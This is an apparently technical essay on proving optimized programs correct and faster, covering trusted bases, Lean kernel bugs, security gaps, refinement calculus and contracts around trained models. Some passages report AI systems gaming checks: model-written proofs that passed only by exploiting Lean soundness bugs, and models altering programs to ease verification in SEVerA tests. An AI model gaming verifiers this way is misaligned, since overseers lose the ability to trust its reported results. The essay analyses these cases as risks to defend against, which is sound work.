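Amdahl's law gives the gain for a whole program when one of its functions becomes faster. If the function takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up of the program = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a function takes 25% of a program's running time and becomes 1.864 times as fast, the average for the rewritten functions in Ye and colleagues' applications. The rest of the program still takes 75% of the original time, and the function now takes 25% / 1.864, or 13.4%. The total is 88.4%, so the program is about 1.13 times as fast. Even if the function took no time, the program would be only 1.33 times as fast.

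The choice of workload can also turn a speed-up into a slowdown. Ye and colleagues describe a rewrite for a special kind of input, such as sorted lists. The new function tests whether the input is of that kind, then runs a specialized method if it is and the old method if it isn't. An agent can prove this function equivalent to the original on every input.

Suppose the old method takes 100 microseconds, the specialized one takes 40, and the test for sorted input takes 5. If 90% of the inputs are sorted, the average falls to 5 + 36 + 10 = 51 microseconds. If only 5% are sorted, it rises to 5 + 2 + 95 = 102, even though the correctness proof is the same.

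### Proving that a rewrite takes no more steps

Some theorems do cover the number of steps a program takes. David Sands developed *improvement theory* in the 1990s for functional languages, in which programs consist mainly of function definitions. In this theory, an expression e′ improves an expression e if, in every program that contains e and stops after n steps, replacing e with e′ gives a program that stops after at most n steps. *The Abstract Machinery of Interaction (Long Version)* (2020) applies the same idea to pairs of abstract machines, which are mathematical descriptions of how to run a program step by step.

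The theory can rule out the endless loops that folding sometimes introduces. Suppose a programmer replaces the body e of a function f with e′, and e′ improves e. Any calls to f in the new body become calls to the new function. By Sands's improvement theorem, the new function improves f, so if f stops after n steps, the new function stops after at most n. Since folding and unfolding never produce a wrong answer, the new function is correct on every input for which f stops. *Positive Supercompilation for a Higher-Order Call-By-Value Language* (2010) uses this argument to prove a supercompiler correct.

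The theorem excludes the earlier example in which id(x) = x became id(x) = id(x). If each function call counts as one step, the old body, x, takes no steps and the new body, id(x), takes at least one, so the replacement is not an improvement.

The model here is an abstract machine with no caches and no memory limit, on which every counted step takes the same time. These omissions matter for an optimization that calculates a repeated expression once and stores the result. *Space Improvements and Equivalences in a Functional Core Language* (2018) notes that researchers have proved that this optimization saves time, and itself proves that it can greatly increase memory use. On a real machine, a program that uses more memory may run more slowly.

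### Proving a number of cycles

A *cost semantics* assigns each program a cost as well as a behavior. CerCo ("Certified Complexity"), a European research project of the early 2010s, connected such costs to real machine code. Its compiler translates C for the 8051, a simple microcontroller. It puts labels in the source code and tracks them during compilation. It then adds up the clock cycles of the machine instructions that belong to each label, and inserts a line into the C source that adds this total to a counter. If a loop body takes 12 cycles, 100 passes add 1,200 to the counter.

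The project's main theorem, formalized in the proof assistant Matita, is that the counter matches the cycles the machine code uses. A programmer can then prove facts about running time by reasoning about the C source. The theorem assumes that each instruction takes a fixed, published number of cycles. This is true of the 8051, which has no cache, but not of a modern desktop processor.

*Worst-case execution time* analysis can handle more complicated processors. Engineers use it for systems such as flight controls, where a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. The analyzer models the processor's cache and pipeline and allows for every state they might be in. It then finds the longest path through the program, given a limit on the number of passes through each loop, and uses it to bound the running time. The bound is valid only if the model matches the processor.

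Upper bounds on the running times of the two programs do not establish a speed-up. Suppose the old program provably takes at most 100 microseconds and the new one at most 80. The old program might always take 60 and the new one 75. A proof that the new program is faster would need an upper bound on its time that is below a lower bound on the old program's time.

### Proving how the cost grows

CSLib, a computer science library for Lean, supports proofs about how running time grows with input size. Ye and colleagues explain that a function returns a cost along with its result, and that a programmer can prove the function's correctness and running time separately. The programmer declares the cost model, which serves as the machine model. For a sorting program, the model might count each comparison as 1 and everything else as 0, so the proof would ignore the time spent moving items in memory.

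A program with a better growth rate can still be slower on small inputs. Suppose one sorting program takes 2n² steps for n items and another takes 100 × n × log₂ n. The second has the better growth rate, but for 16 items it takes 6,400 steps while the first takes 512. The second is faster only above about 440 items.

### Guarantees for an optimizer's choices

*Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (Shyamsunder, 2026) proves a bound on how bad an optimizer's decisions about *inlining* can be. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. This saves the work of the call but makes the program larger, so more code has to share the cache.

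In Shyamsunder's model, each call uses certain blocks of the cache, called cache lines. When x calls share a line, each has a delay of ax + b from that line, where a and b are constants for the line. The optimizer goes through the calls and changes its decision about a call whenever this reduces that call's own delay. It stops when no single change would do so.

About 4,000 lines of Rocq establish that the changes preserve the program's behavior and that the process ends with a total delay at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. The proof also limits the number of changes to

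E × (A × N² + B × N)

where N is the number of calls, E is the number of cache lines, and A and B are the largest values of a and b. With 100 calls, 50 lines and A = B = 1, the limit is 505,000.

The total delay can go up, because the bound is relative to the best possible decisions, not the starting program. Suppose call P always uses line 1, where the delay is 2x when x calls use it. Call Q uses line 2, with a fixed delay of 5, but would use line 1 if inlined. At first P's delay is 2 and Q's is 5, for a total of 7. Inlining reduces Q's delay to 4, so the optimizer does it, but this raises P's delay to 4 and the total to 8. This is consistent with the theorem, because the best possible total is 7, and 8 is less than 2.5 times 7.

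The model also omits the work that inlining saves and the further optimizations it allows. It covers only calls to functions that contain no other candidates for inlining. Shyamsunder presents it as a first step and plans to add details of real processors.

### Is a measured speed-up a provable improvement?

An optimizer with a proof gate usually requires a proof that a change is correct and a measurement of its benefit. A Gödel machine must prove the benefit as well. Its target theorem concerns the machine's future, so timing results from past runs on one workload cannot prove it.

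A proof of speed would still depend on measurement. It would start from axioms about how long instructions take, and for a modern processor, people have to find many of these times by experiment, as Abel and Reineke did. The designers of a Gödel machine would have to do the same before writing its hardware axioms. The proof would then show that the new program is faster if the measured times are right and the machine's future workload meets the proof's assumptions.

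A mistake about correctness can corrupt results without anyone noticing, whereas a mistake about speed only wastes time, unless something depends on a deadline. A slower program is also easy to replace, because the same equivalence proof justifies switching back to the old one.

Small mistakes can still add up. If a system accepts 35 changes that each reduce its speed by 2%, it runs at about half its original speed, even though every change had a valid proof of equivalence. The system can detect this by keeping the original program and periodically timing the current version against it.

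These optimizations are therefore more accurately described as "provably correct and measured to be faster" than as "provable improvement". Calling them "provable improvement" would require a theorem showing that the cost also falls, and the claim would hold only for that theorem's machine model. Ye and colleagues propose that future rewrites come with both a proof that some measure of cost falls and a measured speed-up. Comparing the two would show which cost models reliably predict real running time.

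## What does an equivalence proof leave out?

An equivalence proof leaves out more than running time. The proof relies on definitions and tools that may contain mistakes. It doesn't cover some effects that matter to an attacker, such as a password left in memory. If the original program did something wrong, the new one provably does it too.

### The trusted base

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines CompCert's trusted base part by part. The Lean functions that Ye and colleagues optimized have a similar trusted base.

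| What has to be right | CompCert | A function rewritten in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | C and assembly language | Lean's logic |
| Proof checking | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel |
| Reading the source | The preprocessor and parts of the parser | Lean's front end |
| Running the proved code | Rocq's translator to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | Lean's compiler and runtime, and a C compiler |
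| Producing machine code | The code that prints assembly instructions, the assembler and the linker | The assembler and the linker |
| Surroundings | Libraries, operating system and processor | Libraries, operating system and processor |

The CompCert bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe were all in unproved parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands some instructions into several and prints them as text. In a version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor, this stage printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which inverted every bit of the result. A mistake in the code for copying blocks of memory made CompCert silently produce wrong programs for four kinds of processor.

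A semantics can also be wrong. CompCert's description of assembly language lists the registers each instruction overwrites, but for three kinds of processor it left some out. CompCert kept nothing important in those registers, so its output was still correct. But a developer could have added an optimization that used them, proved it correct, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code.

LLVM's semantics was once inconsistent. Its optimizer relied on two incompatible rules about poison, the result of certain faulty operations, as Juneyoung Lee and colleagues showed in 2017. *Loop unswitching* moves a test out of a loop:

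```
while c:                 if d:
    if d: f()                while c: f()
    else: g()            else:
                             while c: g()
```

If the loop never runs, the original program never tests d, but the unswitched version does. Unswitching is therefore correct only if branching on poison is not undefined behavior.

*Global value numbering* needs the opposite rule. It may replace x with y after a test shows that x = y. If y is poison, the result of the test is poison too. If branching on poison picked an arbitrary branch, the program could take the x = y branch, where the optimizer has replaced a good value with poison. The replacement is correct only if branching on poison is undefined behavior.

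Each optimization could have been proved correct under its own rule, but the two together could produce wrong code. LLVM's developers chose the rule that global value numbering needs. They also added an instruction that turns poison into an arbitrary fixed value, and unswitching can apply that instruction to d before testing it.

### Bugs in the proof checker

A *soundness bug* lets a proof checker accept a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug is enough to "prove" any two programs equivalent.

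*Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Some appeared in Lean 4, after developers extended the kernel to make it faster. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describe three ways to prove a contradiction, all found with OpenAI's internal models. One involved a cache that made the kernel faster but did not preserve its behavior. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes fails to recognize that they are. The kernel remembered successful tests, and if it had found that a = b and b = c, it also accepted a = c, even where the test itself would have failed. Its answers could therefore depend on what it had checked before, and a carefully constructed input could exploit this.

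In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because of another bug in its kernel. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, according to a developers' report that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Monniaux and Boulmé consider such bugs a small risk for CompCert. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but CompCert's developers are very unlikely to prove something false by accident without noticing. This argument is weaker for an AI agent that gets a reward for every accepted proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three proofs by a DeepSeek model that passed only because of a bug in older versions of Lean.

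The guide *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. It recommends comparator, a tool that can check a proof with several independently written kernels. This helps, but the July bug could still get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have that bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the July bug and a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs from September.

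### Proved code that runs differently

Even with a perfect kernel, a compiled program may not match its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When a program requested one byte at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

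Trail of Bits used `native_decide` to derive a contradiction from this mismatch, and Ye and colleagues' acceptance checker forbids that command. But the checker would still have let an agent replace an empty string with a call to this function at an enormous position. Lean would have accepted a proof that the two were equal, but the compiled program would have given the wrong answer. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

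The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In 105 million test runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime calculated the memory needed as 24 + n bytes. If n was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program received too small a block and could write past its end. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error.

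### What it takes to shrink the trusted base

Proving more can remove parts from the trusted base. CompCertELF, an extension of CompCert, adds a verified assembler for x86 processors, and Lean now comes with two verified kernels. *Granite* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the design of a RISC-V processor, so users no longer have to trust the design. They still have to trust about 700 lines that state what the instructions do and what information they may leak, along with models of memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and the program that prints the circuits. A proof cannot show that the physical chip matches its design.

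Combining two proofs is risky because they may make different assumptions. The operating system kernel seL4 has a proof about its C code, but its lead designer, Gernot Heiser, does not rely on the verified compiler CompCert to compile it. He cannot be certain that both proofs make the same assumptions about C, so he prefers to validate GCC's output.

Testing often takes less effort than proof. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in Rocq's translator to OCaml that affected CompCert, yet they note that academics put much effort into eliminating the need to trust it. They recommend checking the assembly semantics against real processors instead. Users can also stay within the proved parts. The developers of a control platform for nuclear plants avoid CompCert's unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

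### Secrets left in memory

The next gap would remain even if everything in the trusted base were right. Suppose a function reads a password and returns a hash of it, a number calculated from the password:

```
read password
h = hash(password)
password = 0
return h
```

The third line wipes the password from memory. Nothing reads the variable afterwards, so an optimizer may delete the line. The function returns the same hash either way, and the optimization has a valid correctness proof. But an attacker who later gets a copy of the computer's memory may find the password.

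*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) traces the problem to the semantics behind such proofs. In that semantics, a function's variables cease to exist when it returns, but in a real computer their values stay in memory until something overwrites them.

Other optimizations can expose secrets too. Suppose a program stores a secret in a variable if it is running with special privileges, and stores 0 otherwise. If the optimizer predicts that the program will usually have the privileges, it may store the secret first and replace it with 0 if they are missing. The final value is the same, but the secret is briefly in memory even when the program lacks the privileges.

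If a programmer declares the password volatile, CompCert has to keep the wipe, because its theorem counts volatile accesses as observable behavior. However, the compiler may have copied the password to a register or elsewhere in memory. D'Silva and colleagues add that programmers often misunderstand volatile variables and that some compilers handle them incorrectly. Turning off all optimizations instead can make a program about five times slower.

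Checking for new leaks is harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can quickly check whether removing unused assignments preserves a program's results, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether the removal introduces a leak. Even for programs with a finite number of states, the leak problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deng and Namjoshi's optimizer removes an assignment only when a fast, conservative check shows that this is safe, so it keeps some assignments that it could have removed.

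### Time that reveals a key

Programmers write *constant-time* code so that its running time reveals nothing about secrets such as encryption keys. In practice, secrets must not affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it uses.

Suppose a program has to choose between a and b according to a secret bit. It can set m to all 1s if the bit is 1 and to all 0s otherwise, and then calculate

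b XOR (m AND (a XOR b))

Constant-time code can return `a` if a secret bit is 1 and `b` if it is 0 while executing the same instructions in both cases. A compiler may replace this code with an ordinary "if". The two versions are equivalent on every input, but the time the "if" takes can depend on the secret bit. An attacker who times many runs may be able to work out the bit. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), it is well known that mainstream compilers break constant-time code by introducing branches.

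Even replacing a multiplication with a shift can cause a timing leak. In an example from D'Silva and colleagues, both sides of a test perform one multiplication and one addition. The optimizer replaces the multiplication by 15 on one side with a shift and a subtraction, since 15k = 16k − k. It computes the other side's result in advance, so the two sides now take different times.

Researchers can close this gap by proving a stronger theorem. They extend the semantics with *leakage*, a list of the branches a run takes and the memory addresses it uses. They then prove that if two runs of the source program differ only in their secrets and have the same leakage, the leakages of the two compiled runs also match each other. Ordinary refinement covers one run at a time, so it does not guarantee this.

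*Formalization of security* reports that existing verified compilers already mostly preserve constant time. Machine-checked proofs now establish preservation for a slightly modified CompCert and for Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code. Researchers have also extended Jasmin to overwrite a sensitive function's data in memory before the function returns, which addresses the password problem.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports the effort needed to extend the proof of Bedrock2, a verified compiler for a simple C-like language, to cover leakage. The project took about 12 months, most of it spent finding the right theorem and proof strategy. One person adapted the compiler's proof, working 18 hours a week for 38 weeks. The existing proofs for the compiler's six passes had about 9,700 lines, of which about 600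 were deleted, and about 930 new lines were added. Defining how some passes change the leakage took about 1,000 more lines.

These theorems still assume that leakage includes everything that affects timing. If an instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others, its running time can reveal a secret even when the branches and addresses are the same. A proof about the processor, like the one in *Granite*, can support the assumption.

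### Faults that carry over

An optimized program that is equivalent to the original keeps its bugs. The part of lean-zip that reads archives has no proof, and it uses the sizes written in a ZIP file's header without checking them. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. A faster archive reader with the same behavior would crash on the same file. A proof gate that required equivalence would also reject a fix, because the fixed program would behave differently on that file.

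Proving that a program satisfies a written specification can reveal such mistakes, but someone has to write the specification, and Ye and colleagues note that even carefully prepared ones contain errors. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This would also be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged, so other theorems have to specify what the compressed data should look like.

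A program can also be written for the wrong goal. Suppose a news site ranks articles by how many clicks they are likely to get, and this favors misleading headlines. An equivalent program produces the same ranking. If the specification is to maximize clicks, a proof that the program meets it will not reveal the problem either. Someone has to decide that clicks are the wrong thing to maximize.

### The same responses, ten times as often

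A faster program can change the inputs it receives later. Suppose a program turns a heater up one step each time it reads a temperature below 20 degrees, and the thermometer takes ten seconds to register the change. The old program reads the thermometer every ten seconds, so each step registers before the program takes another. A version that runs ten times as fast takes ten steps before the first one registers, and the room overheats. Both programs respond the same way to any given reading, but the faster one gets different readings because it has made the room hotter.

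More frequent decisions can also overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose a program decides 1,000 loan applications a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer who can check 1,000 decisions a day catches the mistakes. An equivalent program that decides 10,000 applications a day makes about ten mistakes. The reviewer catches about one of them, so about nine wrong decisions a day take effect.

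This happens only if the program's speed limited how often it acted. If only 1,000 people apply each day, a faster program still makes 1,000 decisions.

The remedies for the robot arm work here too. A proof could show that the heater program still waits ten seconds between steps, given a reliable clock. Letting the program act more often would require axioms about how the heater warms the room.

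## How far does proof reach when behavior may change?

A proof gate that requires equivalence rejects every change in behavior, including bug fixes and more accurate answers. Refining a specification allows some changes, because a specification can permit several results. Ralph-Johan Back, Carroll Morgan and Joe Morris built the *refinement calculus* on this idea, as a set of rules for turning a specification into a program step by step. Back and von Wright's *Refinement Calculus* (1997) requires each step to preserve the correctness of the previous version. A step may therefore change the results, as long as the new ones are also correct.

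### What a program guarantees

The calculus uses *weakest preconditions*, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced. For a program P and a desired outcome R, the weakest precondition, wp(P, R), is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees that P stops with R true. If P sets y to x + 1 and R is "y > 10", the weakest precondition is x > 9. The condition x > 20 would also guarantee R, but it is more restrictive than necessary.

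A program T refines a program S if T guarantees every outcome that S guarantees:

for every outcome R, wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R)

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, treat a specification as a program too, though usually one that no computer can run. They write it as y: [pre, post], which means "if pre holds at the start, change only y and stop with post true". A specification for approximate square roots could be

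y: [x ≥ 0, |y − √x| ≤ 0.01]

For x = 2, this allows any y from about 1.404 to 1.424. Suppose the old program returns 1.41 and the new one returns 1.414.

| Outcome for x = 2 | Guaranteed by the specification | By the old program | By the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > 1.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| y < 1.42 | no | yes | yes |
| y = 1.41 | no | yes | no |
| y² is within 0.001 of 2 | no | no | yes |

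For this input, both programs refine the specification because they guarantee everything that it guarantees. The new program does not refine the old one, because it doesn't guarantee that y = 1.41. A gate would therefore reject the new program if it were compared with the old one, but accept it if it were compared with the specification. The second comparison requires somebody to write the specification, which Ye and colleagues avoided by using the old program instead.

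Refinement, like equivalence, carries over from a part to the whole. Morgan proves that if Q refines P, then replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines the larger program. This property is called *monotonicity*. In the square root example, it means that any caller whose proof relies only on the specification remains correct after the replacement. A caller that tests whether y equals 1.41 may no longer work, because the specification doesn't guarantee that value.

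### From specification to program

Two laws of the calculus describe how a specification may change:

- *Weakening the precondition* makes the program work from more starting states. A specification for x > 0 can give way to one for x ≥ 0.
- *Strengthening the postcondition* makes the program promise more. A tolerance of 0.01 can give way to 0.001.

A developer can strengthen a postcondition too far. Suppose y can hold only three decimal places, and the developer reduces the tolerance to 0. No such number equals √2, so no program can satisfy the new specification. Morgan calls such a specification a *miracle*. The law permits this step, but no further refinement can produce a runnable program.

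Other laws introduce assignments, branches and loops. One of Morgan's examples starts with an array a of N items and a value v that occurs somewhere in it. The specification asks for a position i where a[i] = v. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Split the task in two. First make it true that v occurs at position i or later, then find v while keeping that fact true.
2. Replace the first part with i := 0. This is correct because v occurs somewhere in the array.
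3. Replace the second part with a loop that adds 1 to i as long as a[i] is not v. If v occurs at position i or later, but not at i itself, it must occur at i + 1 or later, so each pass keeps the fact true. The loop must end, because N − i gets smaller on each pass and cannot fall below 1.

If v occurs several times, this program returns its first position. Another derivation could produce a program that starts at the end of the array and returns the last position. The two programs are not equivalent, but both are correct.

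Gardiner and Morgan comment that with the laws, perhaps "the proofs have moved rather than disappeared". A developer still has to prove that one condition implies another whenever a step weakens a precondition or strengthens a postcondition.

### Changing how a program stores its data

*Data refinement* replaces the data inside a program with a more efficient kind. For example, a program that records whole-number readings and reports their average might keep every reading in a list. The new version keeps only their sum s and count n.

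| Operation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the list is empty | s = 0, n = 0 |
| Record r | add r to the list | add r to s and 1 to n |
| Report the average | add up the list and divide by its length | s / n |

The proof needs a relation between the old and new data, which Morgan and Gardiner call an *abstraction invariant*. Here the invariant is that s is the sum of the list and n is its length. The invariant holds at the start, and recording a reading preserves it, so both versions always report the same average. Simulation relations play the same role in compiler proofs. Morgan and Gardiner can also use the invariant to calculate the new operations from the old ones, so the developer doesn't have to guess them and then prove them correct.

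Data refinement can also settle a choice that the old program left open. For example, if the old program takes any task from a set, the new one can store the tasks in a list and always take the first.

The change will break any other part of the program that reads the list of readings directly, so the old data must stay hidden from the rest of the program. Ye and colleagues make the same point about rewriting a whole module, saying that functions called by code outside the module must keep their results but internal functions may change freely.

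### Refinement in large projects

Software can check these derivations. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (2011) reports that researchers have encoded the whole calculus in HOL, a proof assistant. The Isabelle Refinement Framework, built on the proof assistant Isabelle, lets a developer prove an algorithm correct using abstract sets and then replace the sets with efficient data structures. Fiat uses Rocq, another proof assistant, to derive implementations of data types from their specifications.

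The best-known large example is the operating system kernel seL4. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed an Isabelle proof that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, refines its abstract specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools.

Ye and colleagues note that developers have reserved refinement by hand for critical areas such as cryptography because it takes so much work. Tools like Fiat reduce the work but can derive only programs their refinement steps can reach. An AI agent can propose any algorithm it can write and then look for a proof, though so far the evidence for this comes from equivalence proofs rather than refinement of open specifications.

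### Replacements that work for some inputs

The rewrite for sorted lists that Ye and colleagues describe, mentioned earlier, is a *guarded replacement*. It runs a fast program g when a condition holds and the old program f otherwise, so even a gate that requires equivalence would accept it. But testing the condition can use up all the time that g saves. Suppose f searches a list for an item by checking every entry, and g uses binary search, which needs a sorted list. Testing whether a million entries are in order takes almost a million comparisons, about as many as f needs, while g needs about 20.

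The developer can do better by proving that every caller supplies a sorted list. The program can then use g without the test. But the proof now depends on code outside the function, and anyone who adds a caller has to show that it supplies a sorted list too. The first law allows a replacement to weaken f's precondition, but g strengthens it, so g can safely replace f only where the surrounding program guarantees that the list is sorted.

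### Rounding and fast-math

A specification with a tolerance is natural for calculations with fractions. Computers usually store these as *floating-point* numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits in the common 64-bit format, and round the result after each operation. As a result, the order of operations matters:

(1 + 10<sup>16</sup>) − 10<sup>16</sup> = 0
1 + (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) = 1

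In the first line, rounding discards the 1. A compiler that must preserve every bit therefore cannot reorder additions. It also cannot calculate x × y + z with a single *fused multiply-add* instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. The instruction is usually faster and more accurate, but its result may differ in the last digit. GCC and LLVM make such changes if the programmer selects the "fast-math" option. CompCert does not, because its theorem requires exact floating-point results.

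*Icing* (Becker, Darulova and colleagues, 2019) made these rewrites provable by changing the semantics. In its language, also called Icing, a programmer marks the parts of a program that the compiler may optimize more freely. The meaning of a marked part is the set of all results that a given list of rewrites can produce. The compiler may choose any of them, so a fast-math optimization is an ordinary refinement.

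Some of Icing's rewrites have guards, which are conditions that must hold before the rewrite can be applied. For example, programs often check whether a number is NaN ("not a number"). Icing can replace the check with "false" only if another analysis or a manual proof has shown that the number is never NaN.

Icing's theorem places no limit on how far the answer may move. For that, Becker, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML*, developed RealCake, an extension of the verified compiler CakeML. Its users state an error bound e, and it proves that

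|w − r| ≤ e

Here w is the number the optimized machine code produces, and r is the number the original program would produce with exact real numbers. They call this *error refinement*.

One example is a controller for a jet engine compressor. Engineers had already proved that the controller keeps the compressor stable despite small errors, and Becker and colleagues set the bound for rounding errors at 1/32. RealCake proves that the optimized code's rounding errors stay within this bound for all inputs in a stated range. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing a tolerance this way, based on what users of the result can notice. If the tolerance is too loose, an optimizer can discard something they need.

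The fast-math rewrites improved performance on 51 short numerical programs by only 3% on average and 16% at most. Defining constants once for the whole program, instead of every time a function runs, improved performance by 83% on average. This optimization doesn't change any results, so it needs no tolerance.

Similar work on LLVM has only begun. In *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025) report a preliminary Rocq proof for one fused multiply-add, in code that calculates a × b + c. They propose extending it to other fast-math optimizations.

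### How small errors add up

A long series of refinements is as safe as a single one. If T refines S and U refines T, then U guarantees everything T guarantees, which includes everything S guarantees. By the same reasoning, a program still satisfies its original specification after a thousand refinements.

Tolerances don't have this property. Suppose a gate accepts any new version whose result is within e of the previous version's result. After n changes, the only general limit is

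|newest result − original result| ≤ n × e

With e = 0.01, the square root program could return 1.41, then 1.42, then 1.43, and reach 2.41 after 100 changes. Each change would have a valid proof. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in practice, but the proofs do not guarantee it.

The remedy is to compare every version with the same reference. RealCake does this by bounding the difference between the optimized code's result and the exact result of the original program. The reference result r and the error bound e together form a specification, "return any number within e of r", which every accepted version refines. The drift can start again if someone later makes the current version the new reference.

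Keeping one part of a program within tolerance also does not guarantee that the whole program stays within tolerance. The results 1.41 and 1.414 differ by 0.004, but if the program then multiplies them by 1,000, they differ by 4. A program that opens a valve when the result is above 1.412 will open it for 1.414 but not for 1.41.

*On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) gives each variable an ideal value and an actual value. The ideal value comes from exact arithmetic, and the actual value is what the compiled program calculates. Only stated error bounds connect them, so the two calculations may take different branches. If they do, the proof must still show that the final result is acceptable. RealCake's error analysis avoids branches and loops, and Becker and colleagues describe bounding rounding errors in programs that have them as an open research problem.

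### Contracts around a trained model

A proof can also allow part of a system to keep changing. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, apply this to programs that call language models or small neural networks. What a model returns depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can prove much about them directly. SEVerA therefore puts each call inside a wrapper:

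1. A planner, which is itself a language model, writes a *contract* for the call. The contract consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition that a program can check on the output.
2. The wrapper asks the model for an output and checks it. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to a total of five attempts.
3. If all five outputs fail, a fallback program supplies one. The fallback is ordinary code that comes with a proof that it always satisfies the contract.

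Every output that leaves the wrapper satisfies the contract, whatever the model's parameters. The planner then writes a program that uses the wrapped calls. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks that the program satisfies the user's specification. The proof relies only on the contracts, so later training can change the parameters freely without invalidating it.

In one example, the task is to find a formula that fits noisy data. The user knows that the formula must satisfy f(x) ≥ x<sup>0.8</sup> for x between 0 and 1, and f(x) ≥ √x for larger x. The planner proposed

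f(x) = a × x<sup>d</sup>

Two small networks set a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network returns a number outside its range, the fallback moves it to the nearest end. For x below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x<sup>d</sup> ≥ x<sup>0.8</sup>. For x above 1, x<sup>d</sup> ≥ x<sup>0.5</sup>, which is √x. Multiplying by a does not make the result smaller, because a is at least 1. The formula therefore satisfies the specification for every allowed a and d.

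Training then chose a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x). Another proposal, a × x + b with a and b between 0 and 1, did not pass the verifier because it breaks the specification when, for example, a and b are both 0.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested SEVerA on adding the notes that Dafny needs to verify a program, and on customer service conversations. They compared it with the same search without the specifications:

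| Test | Success with SEVerA | Success without specifications | Violations without specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Verifying programs (DafnyBench) | 89.1% | 79.2% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 53.6% | 49.4% | 10.3% |
| Customer service, airline | 52.6% | 44.7% | 25.5% |

SEVerA had no violations. In the verification tests, a violation usually meant the model had altered the program to make it easier to verify. SEVerA's higher success rates suggest that the specifications also helped the planner find better programs, perhaps by ruling out such shortcuts. But some of the differences are based on few cases. The airline test had about 40 conversations, so the gain there is about three conversations.

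None of the gains in the table came from training. Banerjee and colleagues trained parameters only for the formula-fitting task and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, or about six more correct answers on a test of about 50 problems. This result shows that training can improve a program within a fixed proof, but not how much improvement to expect in general.

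SEVerA's proof also assumes that the contracts and axioms for its library functions are correct, and that Dafny correctly translates the verified program into Python, which was used for the training and tests.

### Acceptable changes and better ones

The contract for GSM-Symbolic requires each answer to be a well-formed formula but does not require the formula to solve the problem. All of the trained system's answers were well formed, but 34% were wrong. The fallback alone would also have satisfied the contract every time, without getting any answers right. A proof gate that checked only the contract could not distinguish the two systems.

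Proving that one program refines another does not prove that it is better. The square root specification that allows 1.414 to replace 1.41 also allows the reverse, which makes the result less accurate. A refinement can be slower as well, because the specifications Morgan and Gardiner use do not limit time or memory.

A developer can prevent steps backward by tightening the specification after each improvement. For example, if the developer proves that a new square root program is always within 0.001 of the right answer, that bound can become the specification, and the gate will then reject programs with larger errors. Any program that satisfies the tighter specification also satisfies the old one, so nothing that relied on the old one breaks. This works only for qualities that the developer can state precisely and prove the new program has.

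Even then, a more accurate answer may not be more useful. When a Gödel machine compares two equivalent programs, their outputs bring the same reward, provided timing doesn't matter. But returning 1.41 and returning 1.414 may bring different rewards, so the machine would need axioms about how the number will be used. If the next device rounds it to one decimal place, both answers become 1.4 and the extra accuracy doesn't increase the reward.

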